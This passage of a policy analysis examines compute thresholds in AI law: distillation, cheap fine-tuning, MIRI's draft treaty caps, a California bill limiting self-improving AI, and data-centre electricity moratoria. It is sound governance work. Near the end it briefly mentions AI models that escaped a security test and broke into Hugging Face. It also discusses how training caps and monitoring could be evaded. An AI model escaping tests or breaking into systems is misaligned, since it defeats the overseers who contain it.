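The obvious remedy, an input rule that counts inference compute, would be harder to enforce than a rule on training compute. A training run is one long job for one identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Monitoring those requests also reveals what individual users are doing. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. None of the twenty works well enough against a capable government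 that runs the model itself, and cloud companies cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded to their own computer.

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's worked answers, lets a developer reproduce abilities that someone else paid to create. It takes far less computing power than training a model to find good methods by trial and error.

In its January 2025 technical report on R1, a model trained to reason, DeepSeek compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. DeepSeek first trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, close to R1's own 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B directly by large-scale reinforcement learning, it scored only 47 per cent.

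Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the Qwen model, estimated from its size and its 18 trillion training tokens. Even if each example ran to 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek used the whole set twice, distillation would have added about 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth as many. The distilled model was therefore below both the European and American thresholds. R1 probably was too, since DeepSeek built it on V3.

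Distillation needs a capable model to copy, and the copy is usually somewhat worse, especially outside the subjects covered by the examples it was trained on. Distillation therefore better explains how abilities spread than how a company gets ahead. The exception is a company that trains a very large model, keeps it for internal use and sells smaller models distilled from it, which may fall outside California's law.

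### Cheap further training

Extra training can give an existing model new skills at a small fraction of the original cost. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a very capable model without passing a training threshold: using a lot of inference compute, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a trained model instead of starting from scratch.

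SB 53 counts the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. But the most effective improvements may use so few operations that counting them barely changes the total. LawAI estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and a simple total can miss this gain.

The causes can add to one another. Take a capability that once required 10^26 operations. After two years of threefold efficiency gains it would need about 1.1 × 10^25, and if later improvements were worth another factor of five, it would need:

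10^26 / (3^2 × 5) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

This probably exaggerates the fall, because the studies of efficiency and the estimates for later training may both count some of the same advances. Still, the result is well below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Lawmakers could deal with distillation and fine-tuning more easily than with better algorithms, because only the first two leave a link to an earlier model that a law can mention, as New York's original bill did for distillation.

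### Weak models above the line

Developers also keep spending more on training, which pushes ordinary models above a fixed threshold even as capable ones fall below it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. When legislators chose that figure, only a handful of companies were developing such models.

Far fewer had passed 10^26. Analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment counted only a few in October 2025. Like Epoch AI, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts rapid growth. It forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25.

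McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the projections for 10^26 may be too high, at least in the near term. The projections assume that developers will keep enlarging their training runs at roughly the past rate, but one leading developer released mostly smaller models in 2026. The disclosure also casts doubt on outside estimates of individual models. If a company publishes neither a model's size nor its training data, an analyst may have to infer the training compute partly from test scores, and that method will overestimate the compute used for an unusually efficient model.

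When SB 53 passed, lawyers worried more that it would come to cover too many models than too few. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep", in which cheaper computing and continued investment would bring more developers under the law, and presented the yearly review as the safeguard. A year later, it is more urgent to explain why so many leading models fall outside the law.

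Both errors can occur at once because training compute measures effort and takes no account of how well a developer uses it. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at the level of ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations with the methods of 2024, and that methods have since become nine times as efficient. Two developers then release these models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 2024 | 2026 |
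| Training compute | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Equivalent with 2024 methods | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Dangerous? | No | Yes |
| Above the 10^26 threshold? | Yes | No |

The threshold misclassifies both models, and no other single threshold would classify both correctly. To cover model B, legislators would have to lower it to below 4 × 10^25, which would still cover model A and bring in many other harmless models. To exempt model A, they would have to raise it to at least 1.5 × 10^26, which would leave model B even further below it.

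Something similar has already happened under the EU's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model is above 10^25, while DeepSeek's V3, the stronger model on most of DeepSeek's tests, is below it. The EU can correct such cases through rebuttal and designation, but California cannot. Grok 3 passed California's threshold of 10^26, although the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 did not reach it.

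Revising the threshold regularly would not remove the conflict, because the threshold would have to rise to keep singling out the largest training runs but fall to keep tracking a fixed level of ability. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. At a factor of 4.5, a threshold of 10^26 would have to rise to about 2 × 10^27 after two years to keep singling out the largest runs. If efficiency tripled each year, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 over the same two years to track the same level of ability. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 180.

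Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload stable, but the threshold has the same weakness as any other that only follows the frontier.

### The case for keeping a compute threshold

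Defenders of thresholds can reply that large budgets still distinguish most of the leading developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies because of its computing power and revenue tests. The legislature wanted roughly that result, and those companies include the makers of the best American models.

The most advanced abilities should usually continue to appear first at companies with a great deal of computing power, even as older abilities come to require much less of it. Better algorithms help these companies as well as everyone else. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a small developer can match last year's best model, while a large one can use the same method to build something better.

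McCandlish's disclosure fits this argument. He said that most of Anthropic's models were below 10^26, which suggests that at least one was above it. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. The threshold may therefore still identify the right company while missing most of its models.

That is only a partial defence of SB 53, because many of its duties apply to individual models. The legislature dropped the wider coverage in the July 2025 draft, so a company need not publish a report on a very capable model if training it took less computing than the threshold.

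The defenders' claim also has exceptions. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A company that could produce a leading model on that budget might fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds.

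## Caps on computing power in treaty proposals and a California bill

The thresholds in American and European law mostly determine when a developer has to write reports, run tests or notify an official. Some proposals would instead prohibit training above a certain amount of computing power. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. Its researchers fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. A bill before the California legislature would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may use for AI that improves itself.

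A badly chosen threshold does more harm in a ban than in a reporting rule, because the ban then either stops harmless work or permits what it was meant to prevent.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing models. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set out a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

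| What the draft limits | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's V3. At the prices in Clark's estimate, a run at the cap would cost about $690,000, and a run at the approval threshold of 10^22 about $6,900. A university group spending $7,000 on a run would therefore have to show officials all its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

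Unlike President Biden's order, the draft specifies a bit length. It counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two.

### Sixteen H100s

An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The draft also expresses it as a total processing performance of 15,824, using the formula from the American export rules. A B200 scores about 36,000, so it would count as roughly 2.3 H100s.

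Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work on the same job. The American supercomputer rule of 1994, by contrast, did not combine computers on an office network.

If sixteen H100s run at 40 per cent of full speed for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), they perform:

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations

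Sixteen H100 chips would need about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed and chips running at 50 per cent of capacity, and estimate two years. A large cluster could train the same model in hours, so the draft can leave small clusters alone. Small clusters would also be hard for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think that finding a site with 10,000 chips is probably easy, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

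The lower limits fit the cluster size less well. Under the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days and the limit on further training in about 73 days. The 73-day figure matters more because anyone can download a published model that took far more than 10^24 operations to train and build on it. For small clusters, the limit on further training would depend mainly on people obeying the law or on colleagues reporting those who did not.

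### Why the draft limits computing power

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they regard computing power as an available proxy. Treaties have used numerical limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which avoided arguments over what a verbal limit meant.

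The timing matters because training is much easier to control than use. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, adds that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so a further clause presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The EU also applies a presumption to models above its threshold, but developers can contest it. Under the draft, a developer would need an exemption from the coalition's technical body, which could grant one for work such as self-driving cars or medical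 technology.

A numerical cap is sensible because inspectors don't have to argue about intentions, but the number still has to be right. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because they expect models below that level to be harmless with the algorithms of 2025, and they describe their figures as guesses. They did start from a judgement about danger, which GAO found missing from the American supercomputer limits.

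The draft would also let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

### Why a cap leads to restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would then shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and morally undesirable.

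Average rates also hide sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, by one estimate. An approach other than deep learning might need so little computing that the cap would be irrelevant.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
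- methods of training outside monitored facilities or around the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

These restrictions bring back the problem that counting operations was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide what is general-purpose, how large an improvement is significant and which abilities are cognitive. Applications and general methods are especially hard to tell apart in advance. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked like a particular application at the time.

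The draft gives these decisions to a research division that would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries. That is probably the best available answer, but it means developers would rely on an official's opinion instead of a number they can check. It also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the US rule that some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, and acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional.

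The draft agreement allows training runs above 10^22 operations to use only techniques on a permitted list, so a new technique is forbidden until somebody adds it. The EU's first proposal for the AI Act also relied on a list of techniques, but that list determined what the law covered, so the law would not have covered a new technique until somebody added it. The draft agreement's list should therefore stay effective for longer, though it would also block harmless inventions. It cannot replace the description of forbidden research, because people can develop an algorithm on paper or in small experiments.

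The draft also has to define AI, and it uses the definition in an American bill on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that this definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence.

### The "pause button" proposal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments halt training above a threshold. The proposal relies heavily on hardware. Manufacturers might build chips that stop after a set number of operations, or that work only with a licence that expires. Governments would also limit chip production, keep a register of chips and require sellers to identify buyers.

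The proposal would use tests of dangerous abilities to adjust the threshold, not as the main trigger, because a test can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. If a new model reached a given score with less computing than any earlier model had needed, an expert panel would lower the limit. This gives the panel a reason for choosing a particular number, which the American and European thresholds largely lack. However, repeated reductions would eventually make the limit so low that ordinary computers could reach it, which also worries MIRI.

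The white paper gives 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster as examples of figures that regulators might use. They would not work well together in a ban, because a cluster just under the speed limit, running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would pass 10^25 operations in about three days. MIRI's cluster limit is more than 6,000 times lower, which makes the training cap harder to exceed.

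### How a cap loses force

Barnett points out that a training cap works only while dangerous models need large clusters that governments can monitor and every model below the cap is safe. Chips may spread too widely for governments to find, especially if countries stockpile them expecting a ban. Better algorithms may also make models below the cap dangerous. Published estimates of algorithmic improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a model trained at the cap a year from now might match one trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 operations today. The higher figure is more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

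He also considers which of these failures governments could repair. They could recover from a breakdown in monitoring, for example by switching chips off until inspectors trusted the equipment again. But he thinks better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

The most urgent of his concerns is AI that can do AI research. Restrictions on research assume that governments can keep track of the people who do it, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Governments can't use interviews and employment records to track software. The draft agreement leaves the use of existing models largely free because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote that if such a model appeared, governments would have to control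 its use as well as training. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's evidence that AI has greatly accelerated development at Anthropic suggests that such a model may already exist. If so, by the draft's own reasoning, its cap on training is no longer enough.

### Objections to the agreement

The cluster limit would reach well beyond AI companies, since Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters it covers. The cap on training runs would not apply to a climate simulation, but the computer running it would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. They reply that owners would keep their machines, that sensitive sites could have less intrusive checks and that most applied science could continue. This answers scientists who use chips better than engineers who design them, because the draft restricts advances in making AI chips, and some of the same processes make chips for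 smartphones.

Enforcement of the draft treaty is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues note that very few companies can make advanced chips, which makes new ones easier for governments to track. Chips already sold and secret government projects are bigger problems. The draft would give countries 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities and would let members demand inspections of suspicious sites. Secure monitoring built into chips is perhaps two to five years away, so inspectors would have to work on site at first.

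One suggested technical check is to connect chips with slow cables, because training needs faster connections than answering questions does. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s despite their slower connections, so a useful limit on connection speed would have to be much lower than the one the US government set in 2022. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how well their verification measures would work.

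The largest drawback is that people would go without the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead. They argue that no government should accept even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and that continued use of existing models would preserve many benefits. How persuasive this is depends mostly on how large one thinks the risk is. In a 2023 survey they cite, a minority (38 per cent) of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses people at every task. Someone who thinks the danger is one in a thousand, or that a few years of caution would remove it, has much less reason to support a halt lasting decades.

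Critics also worry that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Supporters reply that superintelligence controlled by a few company executives would concentrate power far more. That may be true, but the comparison is with the worst alternative to the agreement rather than with ordinary regulation.

### California's cap on a share of computing power

California Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to make safety keep up with innovation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits".

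The bill concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading companies use for this work and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Companies would also publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how much computing power they used for safety and how much for increasing capability. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

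*California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) describes an emergency power, which is weaker than a permanent cap because it would not bind companies from the start. The office could set limits only after officials found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems.

Either version needs a definition before anyone can calculate a share. Suppose that a lab divides a month's computing as follows:

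| Use of computing power | Share |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 50% |
| Training the next model to a plan drawn up by people, partly on text written by an existing model | 25% |
| Experiments that AI agents design and run, with a person approving each one | 15% |
| Experiments that AI agents design and run alone | 5% |
| Safety research | 5% |

The Governor's November plan also proposed limits on self-improvement, which Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". The lab's share is 5 per cent under that definition, 20 per cent if experiments that a person approves also count, and 45 per cent if any use of AI to train new AI counts. A cap of 10 per cent would permit the lab's work under the first definition and prohibit much of it under the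 other two, although the chips would perform the same operations in each case.

A company could also easily evade the narrowest definition by having an employee approve each experiment. To prevent this, the legislature could borrow the test for genuine human review from California's rules on automated decisions.

The share also depends on what counts as the total. If the law left out computing used to serve customers, the lab's 20 per cent would become 40 per cent. Limiting the share also does not limit the amount of computing, because a company could double the amount by buying twice as many chips. A company with 100,000 H100s that devoted 20 per cent of them to self-improvement for a year could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, 250 times the largest single run that MIRI's draft would normally allow.

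Safety research is also hard to separate from other research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, so a company near its limit would have an incentive to call that work safety research. The evaluators could verify the number of operations from the lab's records, but they would have to judge the purpose of the work. Becker said the cost of the evaluators' work was still undecided.

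An outright ban would need an even more exact definition than a cap, because a small amount of wrongly classified work would be illegal instead of using up part of an allowance. The San Francisco Focal reports that State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on developing the technology. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes such a moratorium, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill with a confusingly similar name, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) says the bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties.

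Bonta connects the California bill with his lawsuit against OpenAI over the models that broke into Hugging Face. The connection is fairly weak, because a limit on self-improvement would not have stopped the security test that those models escaped from. Slower development might still give companies more time to secure their systems.

The bill covers only five companies, so it should do little direct harm to university science, but it could delay useful products and let competitors outside California catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A partial limit would presumably reduce American companies' lead by less, but it would also gain less time. Bonta responds that California has a particular responsibility because the industry is based there, and that he is "not holding my breath"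 for Congress to act.

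## Limits on electricity and data centres

AI needs buildings and electricity, so a government can also limit it by refusing to let companies build data centres. The government can act early, because a large site needs permits, and usually a grid connection, before anyone can train a model there. A site's electrical load, in megawatts (MW), is also a convenient measure of its size. One megawatt is roughly the average demand of 800 American homes.

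Most of the laws and bills that use this measure are meant to protect the grid, water supplies or other customers' electricity bills, not to regulate AI. The sponsors of one federal bill, however, want to slow AI itself and use electrical load as a proxy for it.

| Measure | Load covered | Main effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill | Over 20 MW with certain equipment, or any load if used for AI "at scale" | Stops construction and upgrades | Introduced, not passed |
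| Maine's LD 307 | 20 MW or more | No permits until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | Pauses some state environmental permits | In force |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | 20 MW or more | Pauses state environmental permits for a year | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| Texas SB 6 | Over 75 MW | Fees, disclosure and emergency power cuts | In force |

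### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the country, including projects already under way. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

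The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* gives two alternative tests for an AI data centre. The first covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its load. The second covers any site with a peak load above 20 megawatts that can also either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (a cabinet of servers) or cool its hardware with liquid.

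The equipment conditions are a sensible attempt to leave out ordinary cloud services. Developers pack AI chips closely together so the chips can exchange data quickly, which means the racks need a lot of power and cooling. A conventional cloud site with air cooling and lightly loaded racks falls outside the second test even at 100 megawatts. But the test would cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting and a large cryptocurrency mine that submerged its machines in liquid, even if neither ran any AI.

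A developer could also avoid the second test. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, a server with eight of them needs about 11, so a rack would exceed the limit of 20 kilowatts only if it held two or more. The developer could therefore use air cooling and put one server in each rack, though this would need more floor space and longer cables.

The purpose test is meant to cover a site like that, but the bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence models" or "at scale". It's unclear, for example, whether the bill covers a hospital that runs a language model for its doctors on its own servers. Only some cases can be decided by the bill's numbers, and the rest depend on how officials and courts interpret those terms.

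The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth of AI companies with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, received no subsidies, created union jobs and had the consent of local communities. Because a new statute overrides an old one, a later Congress could end the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so they matter mainly as a political programme.

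The bill also tries to stop companies from building data centres abroad instead. It would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. At first that would presumably mean nearly every country, including close allies. Unlike the existing chip controls, the ban has no speed threshold, so an exporter would have to know what the buyer planned to do with the equipment. The bill's definition of an AI data centre applies only to the section on construction, which leaves the term undefined in the export section.

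The Associated Press thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS carried as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill has not become law.

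### From megawatts to operations

Converting a limit in megawatts into training compute takes a few assumptions. Suppose that a 20-megawatt site contains only H100s and that each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. (Sastry and colleagues' estimate of more than 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips comes to at least 1.25 kilowatts each before cooling.) Suppose also that each chip sustains 40 per cent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

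chips = 20,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300

operations per second = 14,300 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 5.66 × 10^18

time to reach 10^26 operations = 10^26 / (5.66 × 10^18) ≈ 1.77 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 205 days

The site would therefore need nearly seven months to train a model that California classes as a frontier model. The site would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 20 days and the cap in MIRI's draft treaty in about two days.

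A more efficient chip shortens these times. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, the site can run only 10,000 but reaches 10^26 operations in 129 days. The table applies the same assumptions to the other limits.

| Load | H100s | Days to 10^26 with H100s | Days to 10^26 with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 14,300 | 205 | 129 |
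| 50 MW | 35,700 | 82 | 51 |
| 75 MW | 53,600 | 55 | 34 |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve all of these times.

Under these assumptions, the B200 gets about 1.6 times as much computing from the same electricity. If better algorithms also made training three times as efficient each year for two years, the combined gain would be about 14-fold. A capability that once took the 20-megawatt site 205 days would then take about two weeks, or a 1.4-megawatt site could reach it in 205 days. A limit in megawatts is therefore a less durable measure of AI than a compute threshold, because it weakens as chips improve, not only as algorithms do.

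An official who read the electricity meter also could not tell whether the site was training a new model or running an old one. The same 14,300 H100s could run a model with 100 billion active parameters and, at 2 operations per parameter for each token, write up to 28 million tokens a second for customers, though memory speed would probably keep the real figure well below that. The federal bill would do little to help, because its quarterly reports on each data centre would cover water, noise, emissions and wages, but not the models trained there.

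A moratorium on construction also leaves existing sites running. The owner of an existing cluster of 16,000 H100s could keep training models on it. Such a cluster needs about 22 megawatts and could train Meta's largest Llama 3 model in about ten weeks. The bill does not define "upgrading" either, so it is unclear whether the owner could replace the chips with better ones.

### Maine's veto and New York's pause

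Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on large data centres. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred state agencies and municipalities from approving any data centre with a load of 20 megawatts or more before November 2027. It defined a data centre, without mentioning AI, as a facility that primarily contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, and that controls the conditions around the equipment. During the moratorium, a new council would have studied the effects of data centres on electricity bills, the grid and the environment.

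The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. According to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project with strong local support at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Her objection shows a weakness of limits based only on load, which treat a project that a town wants the same as one it opposes. The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* described another project that the bill might have limited, on a former air force base with 26 megawatts available.

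On 14 July New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that consume, or could consume, 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) stresses that this is not a complete ban. Local permits are unaffected, so a project that needs no discretionary approval from the department can go ahead.

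Accounts differ on how long New York's data centre moratorium will last. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gives a maximum of one year, while Davis Wright Tremaine says it continues until officials finish an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline.

The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the exemption covers Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for AI research at New York's universities. Exempting one public AI project makes more sense if the state is worried about the total load on its grid than if it is worried about AI itself. The word "research" may cause disputes, since a commercial AI developer could argue that a site for training experimental models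 is used primarily for research.

The legislature had already passed a stricter bill. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the Responsible Data Center Development Act passed on 4 June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. A 30-megawatt site can therefore get permits under the governor's order but could not under the bill. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2 December 2026) reported that the bill was on its way to the governor and that environmental advocates and many upstate residents wanted her to sign it.

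The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would also address costs after the one-year pause ends, by requiring utilities to put large data centres in a separate customer class for electricity, gas and water and charge that class the full cost of serving it. This deals with household bills more directly than a moratorium does, because a data centre could still open if its owner paid for the power lines it needed.

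### Texas and the laws about bills

Texas chose to charge and manage large electricity customers rather than stop them. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the legislature was worried because the operator of the main Texas grid expected 130 to 150 gigawatts of additional demand by 2030. The highest demand the operator had met in 2024 was 86 gigawatts.

Texas's SB 6, which took effect in June 2025, sets standards for large electricity users without mentioning AI. The standards apply to customers that request a new or larger grid connection and whose total load at a single site would exceed 75 megawatts. The state's utility commission can lower that threshold if necessary, but cannot raise it.

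These customers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study of their effect on the grid, contribute to the cost of connecting them, and show that they control the land and can pay. They must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to drop this one. Without this disclosure, a developer that applies in five places and builds in one could lead the grid operator to plan for five times the real demand.

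In an emergency, the grid operator can require a large customer with sufficient backup generators to switch to them or reduce its load, but only after the operator has used its other market services. Most large loads connected after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during controlled blackouts.

The 75-megawatt threshold is easier to defend than the one in the federal bill because electrical load measures strain on the grid almost directly. An 80-megawatt cryptocurrency mine, AI cluster or steelworks would each strain the grid about equally, and the legislature intended to cover all three. Better chips do not change how much strain a megawatt puts on a power line, so legislators should not need to revise the threshold as chips improve, though they may want to if the grid grows.

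Some states have also passed laws on data centres' business incentives and electricity rates. In Maine, Governor Mills signed a separate law that bars data centres from some business incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. In July 2026 New Jersey's governor signed laws that include a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, according to a campaigners' press release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026).

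### Splitting a site or moving it

A developer may try to stay below a limit by building several smaller sites. Maine's bill would have made this fairly easy. It defined a data centre as a facility that could be part of a larger building. It also had no rule for adding together facilities with the same owner, so two adjacent 19-megawatt halls might have counted as two data centres.

New York's bill adds together facilities at the same site that are under common ownership or control, including control by contract. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing one building among subsidiaries, but two sites a mile apart would probably still count separately. Texas's threshold also applies to a single site.

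The federal bill goes further by combining sites that are "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected" and under common control. The phrase "otherwise connected" is unclear. If a fibre-optic cable is a connection, a cloud company's data centres across the country might count as one. If only a physical link such as a shared road or power line counts, two sites in neighbouring towns could train a single model and each stay below the limit. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by specifying a connection speed.

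Splitting a data centre into smaller sites adds costs, since each site needs its own land, permits and electrical equipment. How much it weakens a law depends on the law's purpose. Four 19-megawatt sites spread across Texas may be easier on the grid than one 76-megawatt site, so a company that split its load to avoid SB 6 might do part of what the legislature wanted. But if the four sites exchanged data quickly enough, they could train nearly the same model as the single site, and a law meant to slow AI would achieve very little.

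The same difference applies when a data centre moves. If a moratorium in Maine sent a data centre to New Hampshire, Maine's rivers would be spared, but its electricity bills might still rise because the two states share a regional grid. The data centre's effect on AI would be the same in either state, because customers reach it over the internet. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported in July that bills to restrict new data centres had been introduced in fourteen state legislatures, but that most restrictions adopted were local, so a developer refused in one county could still try many others.

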